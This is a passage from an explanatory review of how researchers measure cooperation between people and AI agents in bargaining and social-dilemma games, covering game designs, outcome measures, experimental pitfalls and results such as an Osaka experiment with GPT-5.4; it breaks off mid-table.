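# Measuring cooperation between humans and AI agents in bargaining and negotiation games

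## What are bargaining games, and why put people and AI agents in them?

In a bargaining game, the players gain by agreeing on a division or a trade but prefer different ones. For example, two people may keep $10 only if they agree on how to split it, or a buyer and a seller may haggle over a used bicycle. Economists and psychologists run such games in laboratories, usually for real money, to see how people treat one another in mixed-motive situations, where the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Researchers now also replace one of the players with an AI agent, most often a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots and agents), and record what each side offers, accepts, promises and keeps.

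One reason to study bargaining between people and AI agents is that businesses already use AI to negotiate. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, the retailer ASOS has let customers haggle with a bot named Nibble, and Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods, has an LLM agent for bargaining between buyers and sellers. These games can also help show how much ordinary bargaining depends on the other party being human, because economists already know a good deal about how people bargain with each other and can look for changes when one party is a machine.

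### The vocabulary of a deal

Suppose the owner of the bicycle would sell for $60 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement, and any price inside it leaves both people better off than no sale. The surplus, which is their combined gain from making a deal, is $40. A price of $70 gives $10 of it to the seller and $30 to the buyer. If the buyer's limit were $50, the zone would be empty and two reasonable people would part without a sale, so a failed negotiation is not necessarily a failure of cooperation.

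Usually neither party knows the other's limit, and both have a motive to misstate their own. When a buyer says $70 is all she can spend, her statement is what economists call cheap talk, a message that doesn't bind anyone or directly change anyone's payoff. Promises are also cheap talk unless something enforces them.

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. Every bicycle price in the zone passes this test, since any change in price helps one party and hurts the other. The test can rule out deals only when the parties have more than one issue to settle.

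### Games about reaching a deal

The ultimatum game reduces haggling to a single offer. A proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept one cent rather than nothing, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer one cent.

Real proposers offer far more. In the first such experiment (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), an equal split was the most common proposal and the average offer was 37 per cent, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. When the players returned a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers. Later experiments show a similar pattern. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results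 from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent, with responders rejecting 16 per cent of offers. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, and acceptance falls towards zero for offers below 20 per cent, according to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013).

Refusals matter more to the theory than generous offers do. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and destroys the proposer's $8, so neither greed nor a wish to raise the joint total can explain the choice. Güth and Kocher conclude that people want something besides money, such as not coming off much worse than the proposer. Generous offers are harder to interpret. Responders refuse low offers so often that proposing 40 or 50 per cent earns the proposer the most, so such an offer may come from fairness or from caution. Some experimenters ask responders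 in advance for the smallest offer they would accept, called a reservation value. Selfish theory predicts that this value will be practically zero.

Alternating offers add time. In the version Fu and colleagues ran, two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1 makes an offer; if player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer; if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a last offer, and a final refusal leaves both with zero. Delay is costly: each further stage multiplies player 1's payoff by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4. Selfish players would reason backwards from the end:

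- In stage 3, player 1 could claim practically all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 after two delays.
- In stage 2, player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36, and would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
- In stage 1, player 1 need offer only 16 points and keeps 84. Player 2 accepts at once.

People do not play as the theory predicts. In the 1989 experiment by Ochs and Roth from which Fu and colleagues took their design, the first mover had an advantage, but the divisions missed the predicted figures, and players rejected offers and made counteroffers that the theory rules out. Economists disagreed about how badly the theory fails. Güth and Kocher describe a 1985 study in which the sum shrank to a quarter after the first round. Binmore and colleagues, who ran it, concluded that backward reasoning predicted play fairly well once players had learned a little. Later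 evidence went mostly against them. One team tracked which figures players looked up on the screen and found that they made their opening offers before looking at the sums available in later rounds, so they could not have reasoned backwards from those sums.

Most negotiations outside the laboratory cover several issues, which lets the parties increase the surplus as well as divide it. For example, a buyer and a supplier might negotiate a price and a delivery date. A low price is worth 80 points to the buyer and early delivery 20, while a high price is worth 30 points to the supplier and late delivery 70. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each of them 50 points. A low price with late delivery gives the buyer 80 and the supplier 70, so the halfway deal is not Pareto-efficient. A selfish negotiator would also look for this exchange, since a larger total leaves more to claim, but would pretend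 to care about the less important issue to get more in return for conceding it. People often miss such exchanges because they assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and they compromise issue by issue.

### Games about keeping a deal

In an ultimatum game, an accepted offer takes effect automatically. In other settings, someone has to carry out the agreement and may not do so, and the next three games address that problem. Players don't negotiate terms in them, so they are not strictly bargaining games, but experimenters use them in the same studies because they isolate the temptation to take a partner's contribution and give nothing back.

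In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, used these payoffs, with player A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 1.00 |
| **A defects** | 1.00, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (1.00 instead of 0.60) or defects (0.20 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Two selfish players will therefore both defect and earn 0.20 each, though they would have earned 0.60 each by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. About half of real players cooperate. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 57 per cent cooperated with a human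 partner in a single round. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 per cent for the first of five rounds, in data mostly from college and high school students.

Repeating the game changes the calculation, because players can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose that each round has a probability *p* of leading to another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns 0.60 a round, while defecting earns 1.00 once and 0.20 in every round after that. At *p* = ½, the game lasts two rounds on average and both choices earn an average total of 1.20. Above that point, even a selfish player does best to cooperate with such a partner. If both players know which round is the last, however, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so selfish players defect there, then in the round before, and so on back to the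 first.

For this reason, experimenters often hide when a game will end. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran each game for 50 to 57 rounds without telling the players how many to expect. A long horizon makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since always defecting is also an equilibrium, and people in that study often failed to find a compromise that would have paid them both. Messages between players substantially raise cooperation in repeated dilemmas between people. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with the language model GPT-5.2 as partner, omits a human–human condition without chat because this result is so well established. In theory, messages between selfish players should have no effect in a one-shot dilemma, but in a repeated one they can at least help two players settle on the same plan.

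In the trust game, the two players decide one after the other. In the version that *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes, an investor starts with 100 points and sends *x* of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns *y* points, between zero and 3*x*. The investor finishes with (100 − *x*) + *y* and the trustee with 3*x* − *y*. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each has 150. But a selfish trustee would return nothing, so a selfish investor, expecting this, keeps all 100 points and the trustee gets none.

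Researchers have studied this game unusually often, and *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors typically send about half of what they have, according to the literature summary in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). Trustees vary in how much they return, and Mei and colleagues note that a significant portion return nothing. The amount sent measures behavioural trust, which means making oneself vulnerable to a partner through an actual choice rather than saying that one trusts them.

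The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In the version Mei and colleagues used, each of four players decides how much of a sum to keep and how much to contribute, and every player then receives half of the total contributed. Each contributed dollar therefore returns 50 cents to the giver and $2 to the group. If the players start with $20 each, they end with $40 each if everyone contributes everything and $20 each if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. Many people make the selfish choice and contribute nothing, while others give widely varying amounts.

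### Why chess will not do

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which argues for making cooperation its own research field within AI, sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. Chess and Go are at the extreme of pure conflict. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no agreement could make both better off. A program can therefore beat every human at Go without being able to make or keep an agreement.

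AI researchers had good technical reasons to favour games of pure conflict. When two players have strictly opposed interests, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. But pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and only rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on games of conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They grant that methods can carry over, since a technique from poker research later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games, but a high score at poker is not evidence that a program can cooperate.

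Tasks with fully shared goals, at the opposite extreme, come closer to testing cooperation. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, or in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together, partners have to read each other's intentions and coordinate their actions. But a partner who wants exactly the same outcome has no reason to lie, break a promise or hold out for a larger share. Problems of trust and commitment arise only when interests also diverge, so studying them requires a mixed-motive game.

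### Where the AI sits

An AI can be the opposite party, a representative, or one of two AI players with nobody else at the table.

An AI agent can play against a person who keeps their own winnings. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 600 participants in Japan and 604 in the United States each played a one-shot trust game or prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI. An AI can also represent a person, bargaining in their place without asking before each move. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, the published version of *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, people faced partners whose decisions were made by an AI, in some treatments because the partner had chosen to delegate and in others because of a random draw. Matches between AIs are cheap and fast, and researchers can use them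 to test whether two copies of a system cooperate, but not how a person would respond to an AI in either role.

The same system can fill more than one of these positions. Walmart's chatbot, for example, is the opposite party for a supplier and a representative for Walmart. The system's position affects who loses from a hard bargain. If a program acts for nobody, no one can spend the points it earns, so a person who refuses its offer hurts no one else. Fu and colleagues therefore included a treatment in which the AI's earnings could go towards another participant's payment.

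### From stand-ins to language models

Researchers first used computers in these experiments as stand-ins for human players. A program is a convenient control because it plays the same way against every participant and has no welfare for anyone to worry about. However, Johnson and Mislin found that replacing a human counterpart with a simulated one significantly changes how much people send in the trust game.

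Computer scientists began studying bargaining separately. According to Dafoe and colleagues, research on automated negotiation grew in the 1990s and early 2000s, alongside work on markets and auctions, as part of the study of systems of many interacting programs. In 1997 Kraus argued that this research should address mixed-motive problems as well as shared goals. Some later agents, including those on a platform called IAGO, negotiated with people, typically over several issues or by chat.

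Many algorithms that learned during play needed thousands of rounds to master even a simple game, but a person will put up with only about a hundred. By 2014 some algorithms were fast enough. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues matched 58 people with one another, with two learning algorithms, and with a control program in the style of tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move. The participants did not know which they faced. The newer learning algorithm, S++, which switches among a set of ready-made strategies, did about as well against people as people did against each other, and the older one did worse. Nearly all the participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at one university, so the study compared the algorithms with a narrow group of people.

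LLMs could take the same written instructions as human participants, and they could talk. Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play each role in their games 30 times and compared the choices with those of 88,595 people, though the chatbots had no live partner and no money at stake. Experiments with live partners followed. *Playing repeated games with large language models* includes human experiments in the prisoner's dilemma and in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In *Playing Against the Machine*, each participant plays seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Those who face GPT-5.2 can exchange messages before every round, only before the first, or not at all, while those who face another person can do so before every round. Fu and colleagues had participants bargain in real time for ten rounds with either another person or an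 agent built on a GPT model.

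## How is cooperation turned into a number?

A bargaining experiment produces a record of offers, choices and messages, which researchers reduce to a few measures. One negotiator can score higher than another on one measure and lower on a different one. A claim that people cooperate less with an AI, or that one model bargains better than another, therefore depends on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

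### Choices, offers and deals

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperated. Researchers report it either for one player or jointly, counting only the rounds in which both players cooperated. A joint rate rises when the partner becomes more cooperative, even if the person behaves as before. In *Playing Against the Machine*, when players could chat before every round, joint cooperation was 14 percentage points higher with GPT-5.2 than with a human partner. The participants' own cooperation was about 8 points higher, and the rest of the gap came from the partners' behaviour.

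Neither rate shows why a player cooperated. Even a selfish player can earn more by cooperating in a repeated game, so cooperation in a one-shot game is better evidence that a player cares about something besides money.

For the ultimatum game, the usual measure is the share of the total that the first player offers. Large offers from an AI are as hard to interpret as large offers from people, because either may be made out of generosity or to avoid refusal. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that LLMs sometimes offered a very high share, but attributed these seemingly altruistic offers to the risk of refusal. Experimenters can separate generosity from caution with a dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse and the first player therefore has no need to be cautious.

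The acceptance rate is the number of offers accepted divided by the number made. It depends on both the offers and the person answering them, so a fair comparison between people uses their acceptance rates for offers of the same size, or their reservation values.

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) instead counts acceptances per proposal, so a buyer who refuses four prices and accepts the fifth has an acceptance rate of 20 per cent but an agreement rate of 100 per cent.

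A high agreement rate is good only when a worthwhile deal exists, and it doesn't measure the terms of the deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs negotiate a price with a simulated counterpart whose limit the researchers knew. It counted any agreement as an error when the buyer's limit was below the seller's. When a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement in 99.9 per cent of negotiations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 99.3 per cent. Despite these similar rates, Doubao captured 52 per cent of the available surplus for its own side, while Claude captured 69 per cent.

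### Three books, two hats and a ball

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built a game in which two players see the same pool of books, hats and balls and negotiate by chat over who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to both players. Both score zero if they fail to agree.

Suppose a human and an AI have three books, two hats and a ball to divide. The human values a book at 1 point, a hat at 2 and the ball at 3. The AI values a book at 2, a hat at 1 and the ball at 2. Here are four of the possible deals:

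| Human gets | AI gets | Points (human, AI) | Joint surplus | Share of maximum | Human's share | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats, ball | 3 books | 7, 6 | 13 | 100% | 54% | 42 |
| 1 book, 1 hat, ball | 2 books, 1 hat | 6, 5 | 11 | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| 2 books, 2 hats, ball | 1 book | 9, 2 | 11 | 85% | 82% | 18 |
| 2 hats | 3 books, ball | 4, 8 | 12 | 92% | 33% | 32 |

The joint surplus is the sum of the two gains, and researchers usually divide it by the largest sum any deal could produce. Here that maximum is 13, which the players reach by giving every item to whoever values it more. In general, a program can find the maximum by searching all the possible deals, and this pool allows 24. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018) did so for a similar game with 64 possible deals in each negotiation.

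The deal worth (6, 5) is not Pareto-efficient, because the human could trade the book for the AI's hat and both would gain a point. The deal worth (9, 2) is Pareto-efficient even though its joint surplus is also 11. The human has everything except one book, so the AI can gain only if the human gives up something else and falls below 9, and the human can gain only if the AI gives up its book and is left with nothing. Pareto-efficiency therefore guarantees neither a large total nor a fair division. Even a deal that gives the human everything is Pareto-efficient, so *Prosocial or Selfish?* calls a deal optimal only if it is Pareto-efficient and both players score above zero.

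The joint surplus is the sum of both parties' gains, so it is the same for (6, 5) and (9, 2) despite the different splits. The individual share is one party's gain divided by that sum, so it measures the split but not the size of the gains. The human's share is almost identical at (7, 6) and (6, 5), although the second deal is worse for both parties.

The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains over having no deal, so a lopsided division lowers it, as does a smaller total. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who published his theory of bargaining in 1950. Of all 24 deals, (7, 6) has the highest product. The measure also works when the two parties' points are not comparable. If the AI's values were all ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger and the ranking would stay the same, whereas the AI's points would dominate a joint total. However, the product assumes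 a particular trade-off between fairness and size. It ranks (4, 8) slightly above (6, 5), and someone who cares more about equality could reasonably reverse them.

All these figures describe deals that the players reached. Suppose the AI insists on (4, 8) and people refuse half the time. The AI then averages ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 points and the human averages 2, for a total of 6 out of a possible 13. An AI that proposed (7, 6) and always got agreement would average 6. Insisting on (4, 8) earns more only if more than three quarters of people accept, since 8 × ¾ = 6. A researcher who averaged only over completed deals would give the first AI 8 points and rank it first. Averaging over all negotiations corrects for this, because the result equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average gain per completed deal.

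Lewis and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern with real people. One of their programs imitated human negotiators. Another had also practised to maximise its points, and it planned each message by simulating how the conversation might continue. Against people, the results were:

| | Imitating program | Point-maximising program |
|---|---|---|
| Program's points per completed deal | 6.2 | 8.0 |
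| Completed deals that were Pareto-efficient | 66% | 82% |
| Agreement rate | 77% | 57% |
| Program's points over all negotiations | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Human's points over all negotiations | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People walked away from the point-maximising program so often that hard bargaining gained it nothing overall, even though it looks clearly better in the first two rows. Its human partners ended with 1.6 points less than the imitator's partners.

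Even a complete set of outcomes doesn't show how the parties reached them. In the chip-trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of people and groups of LLM agents realised similar shares of the maximum but made quite different offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) measures how far each deal is from the one with the highest Nash product and from the nearest Pareto-efficient one. It also measures each turn, because outcomes can't distinguish an agent that uses what it knows about its partner from one that merely gives way. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues) measures the concessions themselves, with one index for the timing of a negotiator's concessions and another for how rigid the offers are.

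### Promises, ratings and trust

The promise-keeping rate is the number of promises a player kept divided by the number that were tested. Many promises are never tested. For example, if a player threatens to defect after the partner's first defection and the partner always cooperates, researchers can't know whether the threat was serious. A kept promise also doesn't show that the promise made a difference, since the player might have cooperated anyway. To test whether it did, researchers need a comparison group that can't send messages.

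Researchers also have to decide what counts as a promise. In *Playing Against the Machine*, two coders working independently assigned the same strategy to a player's messages in 77 per cent of cases. A rule-based program then matched the labels they settled on in 87 per cent of cases not used to develop it.

The paper reports that players kept 94 to 98 per cent of their promises to cooperate if their partner cooperated, and carried out 50 per cent of their threats to punish. It attributes both results to the participants, but the counts combine messages from people and GPT-5.2. Its separate breakdown for human speakers implies that people made only about 33 of the 864 promises and at most about 14 of the 108 threats, so the figures mostly describe how often GPT-5.2 did what it said it would.

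Ratings are average answers to questions such as "How fair was your partner?" or "How satisfied are you with the deal?", usually on a numbered scale. They measure things that points do not, including whether someone would negotiate with the same partner again. But people can be happy with a poor deal. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), which rates simulated price negotiations for satisfaction as well as profit, cites a 2006 study by Curhan and colleagues for the claim that people may report more satisfaction even when they gain less. The human who accepts (4, 8) in the division game may be content because she does not know that (7, 6) was available.

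Behavioural trust likewise differs from stated trust. In the trust game, behavioural trust is the amount the investor sends divided by the amount the investor could have sent. Stated trust is an average of questionnaire answers, which put none of the investor's money at risk. The amount sent can also reflect generosity or a liking for risk. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled each kind of trust separately across experiments that compared artificial and human partners. It found no significant difference in either, but the evidence for no difference was strong for behavioural trust and ambiguous for stated trust. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) asked people in two studies which AI partners they preferred, and tested in a third whether the same impressions of warmth and competence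 predicted people's actual choices.

### Inferring a strategy from choices

Two people can have the same cooperation rate but follow different rules. One might always cooperate, while the other cooperates only because the partner has done so. To identify the rule, researchers often use strategy frequency estimation. They list candidate strategies, work out what choice each would produce in every round, and compare it with what the player did. Since people make mistakes, the method assumes a probability of error, γ, in each round. If a strategy matches the player's choices in *m* rounds and misses in *n*, the probability that someone following it would make those choices is (1 − γ)^*m* × γ^*n*.

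Take five rounds in which the partner defects only in round 2, and write C for cooperate and D for defect. The player chooses C, C, D, C, C. With γ = 0.1, four common strategies fare as follows:

| Strategy | What it would have done | Misses | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (repeat the partner's last move) | C C D C C | 0 | 0.59 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 1 | 0.066 |
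| Grim trigger (defect for good after one defection) | C C D D D | 2 | 0.0073 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 4 | 0.00009 |

Tit-for-tat makes this player's choices nine times as probable as unconditional cooperation does. But the method estimates the error rate and the population shares (say, 40 per cent tit-for-tat and 25 per cent grim trigger) that together make all the players' choices most probable, rather than assigning each person to the best-fitting strategy.

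If the partner never defects, the first three strategies all prescribe C in every round and cannot be told apart. Only rounds after a defection help to distinguish them, and higher cooperation leaves fewer such rounds. In *Playing Against the Machine*, they made up 47 per cent of rounds when people played the AI without chat, but only about 16 per cent when they could chat with it. This affected the estimates for GPT-5.2, whose estimated share of tit-for-tat was 90 per cent without chat and 47 per cent with a single chat before each game, with grim trigger accounting for most of the difference. The paper attributes this change to differences in how the humans behaved, and does not conclude that the model switched strategies.

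The estimates also depend on the method's assumptions. If a strategy is not on the list, the method assigns its players to the closest one that is. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) notes that the usual version assumes everyone has the same error rate, and that letting the rate vary makes the estimates more robust. The method also treats mistakes that hurt the player a lot as just as likely as mistakes that hurt the player a little. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) instead uses a model in which the chance of each choice depends on how much better or worse it is for the player. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applied strategy frequency estimation to LLMs, but scored each strategy's fit separately on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a population.

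### A baseline between people

An average offer of 35 per cent to an AI is hard to interpret without knowing what the same kind of people offer each other under the same rules. A human–human baseline lets researchers attribute a difference to the partner if nothing else changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore included only experiments in which the artificial partner performed the task as well as the human one, because people might otherwise be responding to a worse partner. Simulated people are not a substitute for the baseline. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a design that combines human data with LLM predictions, treating the predictions as potentially informative but not interchangeable with human data.

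Keeping everything else the same is difficult. *Playing Against the Machine* compares people who chatted with GPT-5.2 at a laboratory in Lancaster with pairs of people who chatted with each other at one in Birmingham. The researchers changed laboratories because they had run out of participants in Lancaster. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI, to allow for slow responses, and 40 seconds to chat with each other. The researchers expect the change of laboratory to make no difference, and they may be right, but only random assignment within the same laboratory could rule out an effect.

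The baseline also has to match the question. To find out whether chat helps more with an AI than with a person, one needs four groups and a difference between two differences:

(AI with chat − AI without chat) − (human with chat − human without chat)

*Playing Against the Machine* has no group that plays another person without chat. It can estimate how much chat raises cooperation with the AI, and how people who chat treat an AI compared with a person, but not whether chat raises cooperation more with an AI than with a person.

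### What the partner is and what people believe it is

A person who knowingly plays an AI faces two changes at once. The partner may behave differently from a human, and the person may treat it differently because of what it is. A two-by-two design separates these by varying the actual partner and the description independently. Here is an example with invented cooperation rates:

| | Partner is human | Partner is an AI |
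|---|---|---|
| **Participant believes it is human** | 60% | 70% |
| **Participant believes it is an AI** | 40% | 50% |

If researchers always told participants the truth about their partner, they would see only a modest drop in cooperation, from 60 per cent with a human to 50 per cent with an AI. The full table shows that the AI's behaviour raises cooperation by 10 points, while the belief that the partner is a machine rather than a human lowers it by 20. This second effect is called the machine penalty. A designer who saw only the truthful comparison might try to make the AI play better, although in this example its play already draws more cooperation than a human's and the problem is people's attitude to machines.

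Two of the four cells require experimenters to mislead participants, which many economics laboratories forbid. A one-shot game in which both players choose at the same moment avoids the need for deception, because the partner's actual move can't influence the participant's choice. If participants are told truthfully whether their partner is a human or an AI, any difference in how they treat the two comes from belief alone. They may expect an AI to defect, or they may expect it to cooperate and feel free to exploit it. Experimenters can tell these apart by asking participants to predict the partner's move and paying them for accurate predictions.

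Many studies test only some combinations of what the partner is and what participants are told it is. Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were chatting with other people, so their results show how people respond to a program's bargaining, not to the knowledge that it is a program. Experiments on disclosure instead vary what participants are told about their partner. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) focus on partners whom people assume to be machines.

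### Whose money is at stake

Paying participants real money lets researchers conclude that a choice was worth something to the person making it, but the amount matters. Lewis and colleagues paid $0.15 per dialogue and a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score, so a participant who walked away from a program that would not concede gave up at most the bonus. In *Playing Against the Machine*, a point was worth £0.08, so defecting against a cooperator earned 7 points, or £0.56, more per round than cooperating. The experimenters drew one of the seven games at random and paid only for that one, which gives people a reason to take every game seriously while keeping the experiment's cost down.

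When one player is an AI, researchers have to decide who gets its earnings, a question that does not come up between people. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that the studies differed drastically in what happened to the machine's payoff and in what they told participants about it. An experiment with 1,198 people then compared the arrangements. In a dictator game, people were willing to share almost twice as much when a person received the machine's earnings as when they were given no information about the payoff, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. Those given no information tended to assume whatever suited them.

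If nobody receives the AI's money, a low offer to it shows only that people don't care about a machine's score. If a person may receive the money, as in one treatment by Fu and colleagues, a low offer comes closer to showing that people treat someone worse because an AI acts for them. A study that doesn't tell participants who receives the money can't support either conclusion, because they may have assumed different things.

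### Memory, models and prompts

When the same two players meet again, each can build a reputation or take revenge. Giving people a new partner for every game removes those motives between games, so each game shows how strangers treat each other. For the same reason, *Playing Against the Machine* reset GPT-5.2 at the start of each game and left the number of games out of its instructions. If the AI had remembered earlier games, participants would have faced a familiar partner in the AI treatment and strangers in the human treatment. The reset also limits what the results can show, because many commercial assistants remember their users. An experiment on lasting relationships would have to keep the AI's memory and pair the same people repeatedly.

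Results also depend on which version of an AI model is tested. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same instructions and the same simulated counterparts, and GPT-5.4 captured 53 per cent of the surplus while GPT-5.5 captured 61 per cent. A study that names only "ChatGPT" may therefore be impossible to repeat a few months later. *Playing Against the Machine* used a version of its model identified by date, with reasoning effort set to medium, so that every session had the same AI partner and other researchers could try to reproduce the results.

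A cooperation score depends on the prompt as well as the model. *IB-RL* (2026), which uses a version of the books, hats and balls game, instructs the model to maximise its own score, tells it that the other participant's score does not affect its reward, and adds that a moderate deal is better than none. An agent that claims most of the items under this prompt is following instructions, so its behaviour is not evidence of how the model bargains by default. Measuring the default requires neutral instructions, tested in several wordings. Varying the prompt while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse, shows which of the two is responsible for a result.

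### Counting people, not choices

In *Playing Against the Machine*, 54 people who chatted with the AI before every round made 1,620 choices, 30 each. These are not 1,620 independent observations. Someone who cooperates in one round is likely to cooperate in the next, so the thirtieth choice adds much less information than a first choice by a new participant would. If *N* people make *m* choices each and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of *r*, the data are worth roughly

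*N* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent choices. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,620 choices are worth about 167. An analysis that ignored this would make chance differences look like discoveries. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging each person's choices into one figure before testing, or by using standard errors that allow choices by the same person to be related.

Results are also dependent when people play each other, because joint cooperation in any round is the same for both members of a pair. 54 people playing one another therefore provide fewer than 54 independent observations. *Playing Against the Machine* used one observation per participant to test the 14-point gap in joint cooperation between AI and human partners, so the p-value it reports (below 0.001) is probably too small.

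Running one model a thousand times with the same prompt gives a precise estimate of how that model plays under that prompt. But an experiment that pairs a hundred people with GPT-5.2 has sampled only one AI system. To generalise to AI partners as a class, it would have to sample models as well as people.

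## Do people make worse offers to an AI, or refuse more of its offers?

People offer an AI somewhat less than they offer another person. It is less clear whether they refuse more of its offers. Some experiments found more refusals, one found fewer, and others found no real difference. The most detailed evidence on both questions comes from Fu and colleagues, who ran their three-stage bargaining game at the University of Osaka in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 as the AI player.

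### The Osaka experiment

Seventy-eight students took part, 26 in each of three treatments. In the first, they bargained with one another. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's payment. In the third, they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could go to another participant, the human beneficiary. Everyone played ten rounds with a randomly chosen role in each, and the experimenters paid for one round at ¥40 a point. Participants knew which model they faced. The model's prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. The model had a record of earlier stages of the current round, but not of earlier rounds.

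Selfish players, reasoning backwards from the last stage as described earlier, would agree at once on an opening offer of 16 points out of 100. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of value that players 1 and 2 retain after one stage of delay, the general formula for that offer is

100 × δ₂ × (1 − δ₁) = 100 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 16.

The responder's patience matters a good deal here. If player 2 also retained 0.6, the predicted offer would be 24.

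Only two of the 390 opening offers that people made were as low as 16. These are the main results, from the April 2026 version of the paper, which calls any offer below 50 points unfair:

| | Human partner | AI partner | AI with human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers of exactly 50 (out of 130) | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
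| Unfair opening offers that people refused | 15 of 102 | 18 of 129 | 3 of 126 |
| People's average earnings as player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings as player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered less to the AI but accepted its unfair offers about as often as other people's. When a person could receive the AI's points, participants accepted nearly every offer but did not offer more themselves. People did not reach agreement sooner with each other than with the AI, although Fu and colleagues had expected them to. Pairs of people failed to agree in 11 of 130 rounds, compared with 5 of 260 rounds between a person and the AI when nobody received the AI's points.

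### Why people offered the AI less

Fu and colleagues estimate that people offered 3.8 points more to a human than to the AI, after adjusting for round number and personal characteristics. The standard error is 1.4, so the data are compatible with a gap of 1 to 7 points. This range may be too narrow, because the standard error accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for participants' influence on one another. Participants in the human treatment kept meeting in new pairs, so one person's hard bargaining could affect how several others played later.

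Fu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that people care less about fairness towards an AI. However, people might also offer less because they think the AI will accept less, and in this experiment they would have been right to think so. The researchers separately gave the model every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. When it refused, it usually proposed 60 points for the human, worth 36 after the delay. Someone who offers 30 therefore earns 70 points with probability 0.62 and, by accepting the counteroffer, 36 points with probability 0.38, which averages 57. The same calculation for other offers gives:

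| Opening offer to the AI | How often the AI accepts | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
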